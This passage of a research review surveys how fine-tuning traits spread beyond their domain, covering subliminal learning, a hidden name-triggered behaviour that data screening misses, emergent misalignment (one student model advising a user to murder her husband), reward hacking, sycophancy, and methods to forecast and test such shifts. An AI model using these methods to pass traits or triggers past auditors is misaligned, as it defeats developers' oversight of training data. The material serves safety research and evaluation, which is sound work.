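$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ is the number of examples linked to the trait and $n_c$ the number of clean ones. The penalty acts on the task as strongly as $a$ extra examples without the trait would, and on the trigger as strongly as $c$ would. The similarity $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for the same prompts without the trigger. The researchers illustrate the formula with $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$. With 5,000 trait-linked examples, $L$ is then 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated, it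 stays at 0.03.

The experimental results partly fit this. General instructions had no effect in the bird experiment. In the reward-hacking experiment, the misalignment rate was 9.7% with general instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems, well below the 15.7% with closely matched answers. But the formula also implies that trait-linked examples alone can never have much effect on unrelated questions, which is wrong for some data. A model trained only on 1,500 pieces of risky financial advice gave misaligned answers to general questions 19% to 25% of the time. Adding 30,000 ordinary answers reduced this to between 3.4% and 6.4%. So clean data can suppress the side effects of one dataset and bring out those of another. Clarke and colleagues treat their regression as a simplified hypothesis.

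They also suggest how the effect could arise by accident. Some developers train one model on the outputs of several specialised models. If the medical specialist had an unwanted trait, medical questions could have the same role as Michael, and the other specialists' outputs could provide the clean contrast. The new model might then show the trait only on medical questions. Nobody has tested this in a real training pipeline.

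### Traits that leave no visible sign

An auditor could notice an outdated bird name or a gamed test in the training data, but in subliminal learning there is no such clue. A "teacher" model with some trait produces text unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model trained on that text still acquires the trait.

Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues demonstrated this in a study published in *Nature* in April 2026. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* describes the main experiment. The team prompted GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. A student model trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose numbers came from a neutral teacher. Misalignment can pass between models in the same way. One student told a user who was fed up with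 her husband to murder him in his sleep.

These numbers differ from the "evil" sequences in Betley and colleagues' experiment, where a reader could have spotted 666. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) notes that Cloud's team discarded 23% to 38% of the number data for breaking format rules. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that the team also had language models look for the trait in the remaining data, and they did not find it. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed the effect, which suggests that the signal does not lie in particular numbers whose meaning people might recognise.

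The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model, and a theorem from Cloud and colleagues helps to explain why. Let $\Delta$ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. Let $J$ describe how the outputs on the number task respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$. If a student with the original parameters takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ towards imitating those outputs, its parameters change by about $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. The overlap of this step with the teacher's change is

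$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student's first step never goes against the teacher's change, and it goes partly in the same direction whenever that change has affected the numbers. The argument holds even if the numbers have nothing to do with owls.

An invented model has two parameters, $u$ and $v$, both starting at zero. Its preference for owls is $u$, and its output on the number task is $u + 2v$. The teacher is a copy with $u$ raised to 1, so it outputs 1. A student that takes a training step of size 0.1 towards that output moves to $u = 0.1$ and $v = 0.2$, which gives it a slight preference for owls. In a different model whose number output is $-u + 2v$, the same training data would give $u = -0.1$, a slight aversion to owls, because that model connects owls and numbers differently.

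The theorem covers only the first step and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested what happens over a full training run. Their teacher was a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three extra outputs with no meaning. The student started from the same parameters and learned to imitate only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still identified 55% of real handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing.

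During this training, the overlap between the student's steps and those that would improve digit recognition was tiny but usually positive. Removing the overlapping part from each step reduced accuracy to 10%, while the student still learned the extra outputs equally well. The student's ability to recognize digits had come from many small changes in the same direction.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that, in language models, a prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like adding one vector to the teacher's activations. The student learns a similar vector. Replacing this vector's contribution with that of the original model removed over half of the preference. The vectors also help to explain why traits rarely pass between different models. A vector from one model usually made that model's number sequences easier to predict,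 but vectors from the OLMo model did not help predict sequences from Qwen.

Hadley and Gultepe disagree with part of this account. In their experiments, students of a steered teacher learned its vector, but students of a prompted teacher did not, even though they picked up the preference. The two teams used different models, so each could be right about the models it tested.

It is also unclear how robust subliminal learning is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they retrained all the parameters instead of a LoRA add-on. It also depended on using prompts that matched those from training. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from training, but in only 13% without a system prompt. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1, whereas Hadley and Gultepe got preference rates of almost 100% from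 an 8-billion-parameter version of it. Clarke and colleagues did transmit a trait in all nine runs while retraining all the parameters, but it vanished in six of them as training continued. The effect is real but unreliable, so a developer cannot assume that every trait of a teacher will reach its students.

The student may also pick up a different trait from the one the teacher had. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students often become more likely to show related traits, so a test for the teacher's trait alone can miss the change. The teacher also doesn't have to write any of the training text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained a student only on its own answers, each scored by an LLM judge with a hidden trait. They showed that the judge's trait can reach the student through the scores, so anyone checking the answers would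 be reading text the student wrote before it had the trait.

Subliminal learning can also combine with the dilution effect. Clarke and colleagues told a teacher to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists from the unmodified model for other users to the training data, the student answered Michael in German 72% of the time and nobody else. An auditor would have found no German in any example, and a trial run on the 5,000 lists alone would have shown no effect.

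The students' activations fit the regression account. In the original model, the instruction to answer in German shifted activations at one layer by 736 units. In a student trained only on the German teacher's lists, activations shifted 100 units in the same direction when the prompt mentioned Michael and 51 when it mentioned other names. This shift was small for all names and never showed in the student's answers. In a student trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael and about 30 for other names. The researchers compared only two students this way.

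### Did experts see it coming?

Even where the data alone do not determine such outcomes, a theory of how models learn might still let experts anticipate them. Owain Evans and his colleagues tested this by surveying other researchers before releasing the insecure-code result in February 2025, according to his description, which is reproduced in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025). The respondents rated how surprising they would find each item in a long list of possible experiments and results, which included the real ones. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the model's references to Hitler and its hostility to humans.

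After publication, some people said they would have expected the result. Evans replied to one of them, as quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, that researchers who had not seen the result did not expect it. The survey hid the true results in a list, which is a sensible guard against hindsight, but Evans called it a "little survey" in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, and it concerned a single finding. Rating how surprising a result would be is also easier than forecasting it unprompted, so the survey probably overstates the respondents' foresight. Evans added in the interview that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

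Researchers may be getting better at predicting the outcome. Hahm and colleagues derived their main hypothesis from persona selection and earlier work on fictitious characters, and the experiment confirmed it. However, they knew exactly what text about Ducky their models had been trained on. A developer with trillions of tokens of pretraining text knows much less about what that text contains, which makes prediction much harder.

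### What data screening can still do

Screening the data is still useful. A competent reviewer would reject a function that lets every account alter a copied file, or a recipe with a poisonous ingredient, and an LLM judge could find many such examples automatically. Several of the largest effects in controlled experiments came from data this obviously bad. Removing it takes little effort and also prevents the narrow harm the model would learn from it.

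Reviewers have to read the whole training example, because a screen that scored only the assistant's answers could not distinguish Betley and colleagues' insecure code dataset from the version in which users openly asked for insecure code.

Screening is weaker at ranking datasets by their side effects. A screen would reject deliberately insecure code and accept harmless aesthetic preferences, but Gupta and colleagues point out that training on the preferences produced a misalignment rate comparable to the 4.0% that an earlier study found after training on the code.

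If 10 of a company's 1,000 datasets would cause a harmful cross-domain shift, and 7 of those were visibly flawed, a perfect screen for visible flaws would remove the 7 and let the other 3 through. These proportions are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Researchers deliberately produced the cases described here, so accidental ones may be rare.

Screening training data is still useful, because finding objectionable examples is a good reason to fix a dataset. But when reviewers find none, they still don't know what a particular model will learn from the data, since that also depends on the model's history and the other data in the mix. Any forecast has to take the model into account as well. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from training data, therefore makes a separate prediction for each combination of model, dataset and kind of misbehaviour.

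## Can the spread be forecast?

A developer could try to forecast a cross-domain shift before training, from the dataset and the current model, or after training, from a cheap measurement of the new model. A forecast before training is worth more because it could prevent a harmful run. After training, the job is easier. The developer could in principle test the new model on every subject, but there are always more subjects than anyone has time for. If the rate of unsafe answers in one domain gave a good estimate of the rate in another, the developer could skip many of those tests. (Replaying users' past conversations through the new model is a separate approach, which needs no such link between domains.)

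### Adding the data to a model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to imitate the effect of training without changing any parameters. They named the task Data2Behavior and published their method in February 2026. They run each training example through the current model, record the activations at the example's last token, and average them. At layer $l$, with $n$ examples, this gives

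$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

They then ask the model test questions and add this average to its activations $a^{(l)}$ at every layer:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar{h}^{(l)}$$

The scale $\alpha$ sets how strongly the data affect the answers. If the examples contain a faint preference for pandas, the average should contain a trace of it, and a large enough $\alpha$ should make that trace show in the answers. The method resembles steering with a persona vector, but it doesn't need examples of a trait and its opposite.

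The main test used data with a hidden preference for a particular target, as in subliminal learning. One dataset contained number sequences with a hidden preference for pandas, and three others contained ordinary short answers with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, New York City or the UK. People and language models screened the examples, which then appeared unrelated to their targets. The team asked Qwen3-14B for its favourite animal, leader or place, and counted how often the response named the target.

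| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training | Forecast change (points) | Actual change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% | +12.4 | +16.6 |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% | +7.6 | +5.8 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% | +12.6 | +89.0 |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% | +7.2 | −72.4 |

Wang and colleagues describe the predictions as reliable, which is fair for pandas and the UK. But a developer relying on them would have expected the model to name Reagan about one time in five, and it named him almost every time. The preference for New York was forecast to rise but nearly vanished. All four forecast changes lie between 7 and 13 percentage points, while the actual changes run from −72 to +89, so the forecasts barely distinguish a slight change from a near-total one. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2%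 and the actual rate was 63.4%.

In the New York result, the method may have detected a small push towards the city. Fine-tuning on comparable data with no hidden preference also reduced the model's preference for New York, and to a lower level (0.8% rather than 3.4%). But a developer needs to know what the new model will do, and here the ordinary effect of fine-tuning was far larger than the effect of the hidden preference.

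The choice of scale raises another doubt. The team tried values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. In an appendix, they describe this as the result at the largest scale where the model still writes coherently, which a developer could find without knowing the outcome. If "best" instead meant the highest rate, the method could never forecast a fall, because the scales tried include 0, which leaves the model unchanged. With an average from 32 of the Reagan examples, the forecast was 18.8% at a scale of 1, 21.4% at 2 and 3.2% at 3, where the model begins to produce nonsense. The team also recorded a forecast as 0% whenever the predicted shift was below a threshold that varied by model and task.

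A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge both scored zero on every dataset, even though the judge's instructions explained subliminal learning and listed signs to look for. These scores were nearly inevitable because similar screening had already removed the examples such checks catch. The comparison shows that activations can carry information that survives screening, but it provides little evidence of how well screening works on unfiltered data.

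The team also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give harmful answers to 200 prompts designed to extract them. Before training, it did so 40.75% of the time. The team predicted that training on each of four datasets would raise this rate, and each did, but the two datasets with the highest forecasts produced the smallest increases. For example, harmless instructions with no safety topic were forecast to raise the rate to 52.1% but raised it only to 44.85%, while secure code was forecast to raise it to 45.05% and raised it to 47.85%.

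The panda forecast took 449 seconds of processor time, compared with 2,519 seconds (42 minutes) for the fine-tuning. A developer who can train the model in 42 minutes may as well do so and test the result. The time saved would matter for a large run on mixed data, but that case is harder to forecast. Every example in these datasets came from a source with the hidden preference, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that mixing in normal examples would make the task more complex.

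### Which values move together

A forecast could still be useful if it only ranked the likely side effects, because a developer would then know which ones to test first. In October 2026, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and respecting a user's choice after voicing concerns.

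The team found enough public preference data to train models on 49 of the 66 values, one value per model. They used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and two training methods, preference tuning on 4,000 pairs of answers and fine-tuning on 5,000 synthetic ones. They then tested each model on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict, and used a language model to score how closely its answers followed each of the 66 values.

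For each base model and method, the results form a table with 49 rows and 66 columns, which the team calls a generalisation matrix. Let $a$ be how far the model follows value $v_2$ before training, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $a'$ how far it does so after training on value $v_1$. The entry is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \geq a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

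A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of the gap to 1, which gives 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 loses half of the starting value, which gives −0.5.

In the matrix for the preference-tuned Qwen3-8B, the average entry for the value being trained was 0.33. Entries for all other values averaged 0.18, ignoring sign, and the worst entry in the matrix was −0.79. A typical side effect was therefore more than half as large as the intended effect, even though the training data promoted one desirable value at a time.

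To forecast the matrix, the team represented each value as a list of numbers and compared the lists. They tried five representations:

- an embedding of the value's written description, which is a list of numbers that a separate model computes to capture a text's meaning
- the difference between the embeddings of answers that follow the value and answers that oppose it
- the difference in parameters between a model fine-tuned to follow the value and one fine-tuned to oppose it
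- a persona vector for the value
- the direction in which preference tuning on the value would first push the model's activations

If two values have similar lists, training on one should strengthen the other. The team measured the rank correlation between similarity and the entries of $G$, excluding cases where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the same. The best methods, which use activations, reached 0.45, while written descriptions reached 0.05. The team put the highest correlation any method of this kind could reach at 0.89 rather than 1, because similarity is symmetric, while training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty.

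If similarity and effect follow a roughly normal joint distribution, a rank correlation of 0.45 means that a developer comparing activations could identify the more positive of two side effects about 65% of the time. Comparing written descriptions would work 52% of the time, and chance would give 50%. Comparing activations is therefore modestly useful for predicting side effects, while comparing the wording of two values tells a developer almost nothing about them.

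Computing persona vectors from the preference pairs used in training, instead of from generic examples of the value, improved the forecast so little that the gain could be chance. The method therefore forecasts the usual effect of promoting a value, and would probably miss a side effect caused by a peculiarity of one dataset.

In the team's own results, the side effects measured in one model predicted those in another better than any of the five representations did. The matrices from different models and training methods had an average rank correlation of 0.76 with one another, and between 0.87 and 0.94 when the method was the same. By the same conversion, a correlation of 0.76 gives the right order about 78% of the time. A developer could therefore train a small model on each value, measure the side effects and use them to rank those of a larger model. Still, a good ranking does not give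 the size of each effect, and Domingues and colleagues found that the same datasets changed some models far more than others. Liu's models were also all base models with little or no earlier post-training, unlike an assistant that has been through several rounds of it.

Similarity between persona vectors may also help a developer choose which values to train together. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values. They then took an answer that violated one of those values, inserted it into a conversation as if the model had written it, and had the user ask for more. Models trained on sets with more similar persona vectors returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When similarity was measured from the written descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which could be chance.

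A persona vector can be compared directly with training data too. Each training answer produces activations, and projecting them onto the vector gives one number for how strongly the answer expresses the trait:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $h$ is the answer's average activation and $v$ the persona vector. Suppose the training answers have an average projection of 3 on a sycophancy vector, and the model's own answers to the same prompts have an average of 1. Training towards the data should then make the model more sycophantic. The same calculation on a model's activations before and after fine-tuning gives a measure of how far it has moved. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, cite work by Chen and colleagues from 2025 in which activation shifts towards a persona direction predicted changes in behaviour. A developer needs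 a separate vector for every trait, however, so the projection cannot reveal a trait nobody thought to look for.

### Forecasting lost skills

Changes in skill may be easier to forecast than changes in values, because knowledge tests give a clear score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, fine-tuned three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on LIMO, a set of 817 mathematics problems with worked solutions. They measured how the models' scores changed on 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell by 9.8% in engineering and by 0.2% in law.

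Their forecast uses the features of a sparse autoencoder. To predict which features fine-tuning will change, they prompt the model with two worked solutions from the mathematics training set, followed by a new problem, and record the 100 features whose activity changes most. Examples in a prompt do not change the model's parameters, yet 57 of these 100 features were also among the 100 that fine-tuning changed most. The team then puts five worked examples from another subject, such as engineering, in the prompt and measures how much the activity of the same 100 features changes. If it changes a lot, the mathematics training should strongly affect engineering.

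Across the three models, this transfer score correlated with the size of the actual change at 0.77 to 0.81. For Qwen, comparing the model's activations on mathematics and on the other subject without first picking out the features likely to change gave a correlation of only 0.11. The team calculated the main correlations using only the subjects with the largest and smallest changes. Leaving out the middle cases tends to raise a correlation, so it would probably be lower across all 14 subjects.

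The score also measures the size of a change but not its direction. That mattered little here because nearly every subject got worse, but a developer who wants to know whether medical advice will become safer or more dangerous needs to know the direction of the change more than its size.

The correlation was low for reinforcement learning. It became strong again when Zhang and colleagues replaced the 100 guessed features with those that reinforcement learning had actually changed, so the problem lies in guessing which features will change. Fine-tuning data contain answers that can be put in a prompt, but in reinforcement learning the model has yet to find the answers that will earn a reward. This gap is serious because a reward was the suspected cause in both of OpenAI's published cases.

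Where the score works, it can guide which training examples to add. The team added 220 examples from engineering and law to the mathematics data, in proportion to the two subjects' scores. Qwen then performed more evenly across both subjects, but gained 5.4 points on a mathematics test instead of 6.6.

### Training a model to predict itself

Examples in a prompt are often a poor substitute for fine-tuning when the question comes from a different domain than the examples. A model may ignore a few examples of bad advice in its prompt but become broadly misaligned after training on thousands. Some researchers have therefore tried to train a model to eliminate this difference between the effects of prompting and fine-tuning.

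Researchers assembled 100 datasets of slightly harmful advice on subjects such as careers, education and finance. They fine-tuned copies of a model on these datasets and recorded the copies' answers to questions from other subjects. Then they used 50 of the subjects to train the original model to predict a copy's answer to a question, given a few examples from that copy's training data. For subjects left out of this training, a 4-billion-parameter model forecast the harmfulness of the answers more accurately than it did without the training, and more accurately than the simple method of reusing results from other datasets. A 0.5-billion-parameter model did worse than that simple method, but its copies gave much the same answers whatever their training data, which left little to forecast.

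A person could have made many of these forecasts, such as that training on bad career advice would lead to bad financial advice. The dataset of German city names is a harder test. After training on it, a model named Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an overly aggressive one. The method had forecast Belgium and Montenegro. The researchers also tried to reproduce several other kinds of surprising generalisation in models of up to 14 billion parameters but could not, so they had too few cases to test the method on surprising results, where a developer would need it most.

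### What a short trial run can reveal

A developer can also start the training, watch it for a while and stop if the signs are bad. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, analyse how much such a trial can tell. They consider the final score $R$ of a fine-tuning run, which can differ even between runs with identical settings. After a trial that uses an amount of computation $c$, the best possible forecast has an average squared error of

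$$L(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_c) - \mathrm{Var}(R \mid I_\infty)\big]$$

Here $I_c$ is what the developer knows after the trial and $I_\infty$ is everything that trials of any length could reveal. A longer trial reduces only the second term. If chance alone makes otherwise identical runs end about 5 points from their average, no forecast can have a typical error below 5 points.

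Luo and colleagues find that tasks differ in how much a trial helps. For some, the data and model largely determine the result, so watching the run adds little. For others, the useful signs appear late, and for a third group chance dominates however long the trial lasts. They studied scores on the trained task, but the formula follows from the definition of variance, so it also holds for a rate of unsafe medical answers. To apply it there, the developer would have to ask the partly trained model medical questions. Such checks can reveal a problem early in a run, as Betley and colleagues found in their insecure-code experiment.

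### From one domain's rate to another's

After training, the developer can measure how often the new model shows a trait in one domain and use that rate to estimate the rate in another. In November 2026, Mukherjee and colleagues reported a regular relationship between the two rates. They fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, and separately on sycophantic answers about law or medicine. They varied the learning rate (the size of each training step), the number of examples, the LoRA rank and other settings. An LLM judge then measured the share of unsafe or sycophantic answers in the training domain and in several others, such as cooking, home repairs and finance.

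Plain percentages are awkward for this comparison because they cannot go below 0 or above 100, so a relationship between them usually bends near the ends. The probit transformation removes those limits. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the point $z$. Its inverse, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns a rate into a point on the curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. After this transformation, the results lie close to a straight line:

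$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the in-domain and out-of-domain rates, $\alpha$ is the intercept and $\beta$ the slope.

A simple assumption is enough to produce such a line. Suppose training gives the model a single overall tendency $\theta$ towards unsafe advice. In domain $d$, the model gives an unsafe answer whenever $k_d\theta$ plus some random variation between questions exceeds a threshold $t_d$. If the variation follows a standard bell curve, the rate is

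$$p_d = \Phi(k_d\theta - t_d), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Phi^{-1}(p_d) = k_d\theta - t_d$$

Writing this equation for both domains and eliminating $\theta$ gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = \underbrace{\left(\frac{k_{\text{out}}}{k_{\text{in}}}t_{\text{in}} - t_{\text{out}}\right)}_{\alpha} + \underbrace{\frac{k_{\text{out}}}{k_{\text{in}}}}_{\beta}\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

The slope is then the tendency's influence in one domain relative to its influence in the other. A higher learning rate or more data would change $\theta$ and move the model along the line without changing the line. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted their lines to the data and did not test this assumption, but it is consistent with the evidence that many kinds of bad behaviour share a representation.

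Suppose a pair of domains, invented for illustration, has an intercept of −0.5 and a slope of 0.8. If half of the in-domain answers are unsafe, $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$, and the forecast is $\Phi(-0.5)$, or about 31%. If 90% are unsafe, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) \approx 1.28$. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 0.5 gives about 0.525, so the forecast is $\Phi(0.525)$, or about 70%. If 10% are unsafe, the forecast is about 6%.

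### How well the line holds

For a given pair of domains, results from all five models fell near the same line, even though one of them, Falcon Mamba, does not use the transformer design of the other four. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 when the line explains all the variation and 0 when it explains none. $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for the 14 pairs in their main results, and it was 0.97 for medicine and home repairs.

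Fitting a line to measured points is easier than forecasting new ones, so the team tested the line's forecasts by leaving out one model at a time. They fitted the line to the other four models and used it to forecast the missing model's out-of-domain rates from its in-domain rates. The median $R^2$ in these tests was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Leaving out both Qwen models together lowered the medians only slightly, to 0.92 and 0.65.

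A held-out $R^2$ is negative when the forecasts are worse than using the left-out model's own average for every run. This happened in 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice and in none of the 40 on sycophancy. In the worst case, which used Olmo 3's training on extreme sports to forecast unsafe cooking advice, $R^2$ was −6.81 although the typical error was 14.3 percentage points. It was so low mostly because Olmo 3's rate of unsafe cooking advice changed little between runs. Olmo 3's slope from extreme sports to medicine was also only 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. A developer who applied the other models' line to Olmo 3 would have overestimated how fast its unsafe medical advice rises with its unsafe sports advice.

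The forecasts were typically off by about 10 percentage points for both traits across all the tests. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that gives 10% unsafe answers from one that gives 60%, but too imprecise to predict the invented cookery assistant's 3.9-point rise in unsafe medical answers. Errors are probably smaller when rates are close to zero, but with 85 to 396 test questions per domain, the experiment could not have measured a rate of 1 in 1,000.

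The rates also depend heavily on the judge's criteria. Of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4% were unsafe by the team's own criteria, while 4.3% were misaligned by those of Betley and colleagues. Each set of criteria produced a roughly straight line, and the two slopes were similar. A developer can therefore use either set, but must use the same one to fit the line and to measure the new model.

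### Training only the later layers

For Qwen2.5-14B, Mukherjee and colleagues compared different LoRA ranks and amounts of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training. Neither changed the slope of the line by more than 0.13. Training more gently with these settings can reduce unsafe answers in other domains, but mostly because the model also learns less in the domain the developer chose.

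Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. The team trained only three consecutive layers at a time. After training on medical advice, the slope for home repairs was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. Training the last three gave a lower slope than training the first three in all ten pairs of unsafe-advice domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model. For Qwen2.5-14B, it also gave a lower slope than training every layer, by a median of 0.28.

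A lower slope does not guarantee fewer unsafe answers, since the intercept may differ too. The team matched runs that trained the first three layers with runs that trained the last three and had learned the trait almost equally well, with in-domain rates within 2 percentage points. Across 1,450 comparisons, training the last three layers instead of the first three reduced the out-of-domain rate by a median of only 2 points, but many of these models had barely learned the trait, so there was little to spread. Where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, the median reduction was 28 points, and training the last layers gave the lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons. More than three quarters of the 1,450 comparisons came from a single model, Qwen2.5-14B.

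Nobody knows why depth matters. Steering did not show the similar pattern that would be expected if later layers simply had less influence on unsafe behaviour. Adding an unsafe direction to the activations worked best in the middle layers, and its slope did not fall steadily with depth.

For sycophancy, the out-of-domain rate was roughly equal to the in-domain rate whether the team trained the first three layers or the last three. For example, a model that flattered users in 60% of its legal answers would do so in about 60% of its financial ones. This makes the spread of sycophancy easy to forecast but hard to contain, at least by choosing which layers to train.

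### What a developer must know first

Each line covers one trait and one ordered pair of domains. With 20 domains there are 380 ordered pairs, so a company that tracks ten traits would need 3,800 lines. One fine-tuned model can supply points for many pairs, so the company needs many fewer training runs than lines, but someone still has to test those models in every domain of interest. A line saves work on later models only if their training resembles the runs that produced its points.

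The forecast also works only if the trait appears in the training domain. All of the datasets in this experiment displayed the behaviour the team later looked for elsewhere. The cookery company trained on excellent answers, so its in-domain rate of unsafe advice would be near zero before and after training, and the line would forecast no change in medicine. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to adopt a warm tone, but the side effect was a loss of accuracy. Training on out-of-date bird names spreads a whole historical outlook, which a count of old names does not measure.

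A developer who had noticed flattery in legal answers could use the line to estimate how much to expect in financial answers. In April 2025, OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy in any domain, so the company had no in-domain rate to start from.

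## How can a changed model be tested outside its training domain?

Developers who cannot predict a side effect have to test the candidate model for it. If they suspect a particular behaviour, such as unsafe medical advice, it is enough to count how often it occurs before and after the change. Otherwise they need a method that searches for differences between the original and changed models, and these methods are newer and less reliable.

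### A before-and-after test

The invented cookery company could test its new assistant like this:

1. It freezes the old model and the candidate, along with their system prompts and sampling settings.
2. It trains a control, which is another copy of the old model fine-tuned with the same settings on the same number of harmless examples.
3. It writes prompts for every domain and behaviour it cares about before anyone sees the candidate's answers.
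4. It puts the same prompts to all three models.
5. It removes the models' names, shuffles the answers and has a judge score them against written criteria.
6. It calculates a separate rate for each behaviour in each domain, because an average could hide a bad result in one of them.

The control separates the effect of the data from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Suppose the old model gives 1 unsafe medical answer per 1,000, the control 3 and the candidate 40. The total shift is 39 per 1,000, of which 2 come from fine-tuning in general and 37 from the data. If the control had also reached 40, rewriting the cookery answers would not have helped, and the company should have looked at its training settings instead. Users experience the total shift whatever its cause, so the release decision should rest on comparing the candidate with the old model.

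A good control differs from the candidate only in the feature being tested. For their control, Betley and colleagues paired the same 6,000 coding prompts with secure code. The cookery data contain nothing harmful to replace, so the company could train its control on the old model's answers to the same cookery questions. Two training runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently, so training several copies of the candidate and the control shows how much of a gap between them is due to chance.

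Some prompts should imitate the training format, because a model can answer plain questions harmlessly and still give misaligned answers in the format it was trained on. The cookery company might ask for medical advice laid out as a recipe, with ingredients and numbered steps.

Even with the names removed, an answer's length can help reveal which model wrote it. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) examined a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original. A judge biased against short answers could give the fine-tuned model a lower score for length alone, so the company should check length separately.

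Repeating the scoring with a second judge also helps show whether the results depend on the choice of judge. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI ranked 15 models by how often a judge found any misalignment in their answers. With a different judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. Both judges were OpenAI models, though, so they may share a bias.

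### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the candidate gives $n$ medical answers and none is unsafe. If the true rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model gives 800 test answers and none are unsafe, its true rate of unsafe answers could still be almost 0.4%, or about 3,750 a day if it answers a million medical questions daily. Lowering that upper limit to 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 answers with no failures. Sheahan and Carroll sampled about 100,000 answers per model in their main experiment, enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the true rate is 0.003%.

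The company could also get 800 answers by asking each of eight questions a hundred times, but it would learn mostly about those eight questions. With $m$ answers per question and a correlation of $\rho$ between answers to the same question, $n$ answers provide roughly as much information as $n/(1+(m-1)\rho)$ independent ones. If $\rho$ is 0.1, the 800 answers are equivalent to about 73 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 4%. Adding more questions therefore usually helps more than collecting more answers to each.

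Comparing two models takes more data than bounding one rate. To distinguish rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five, each model must give about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

answers. The number varies widely:

| Old rate | New rate | Answers needed per model |
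|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 11% | about 14,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

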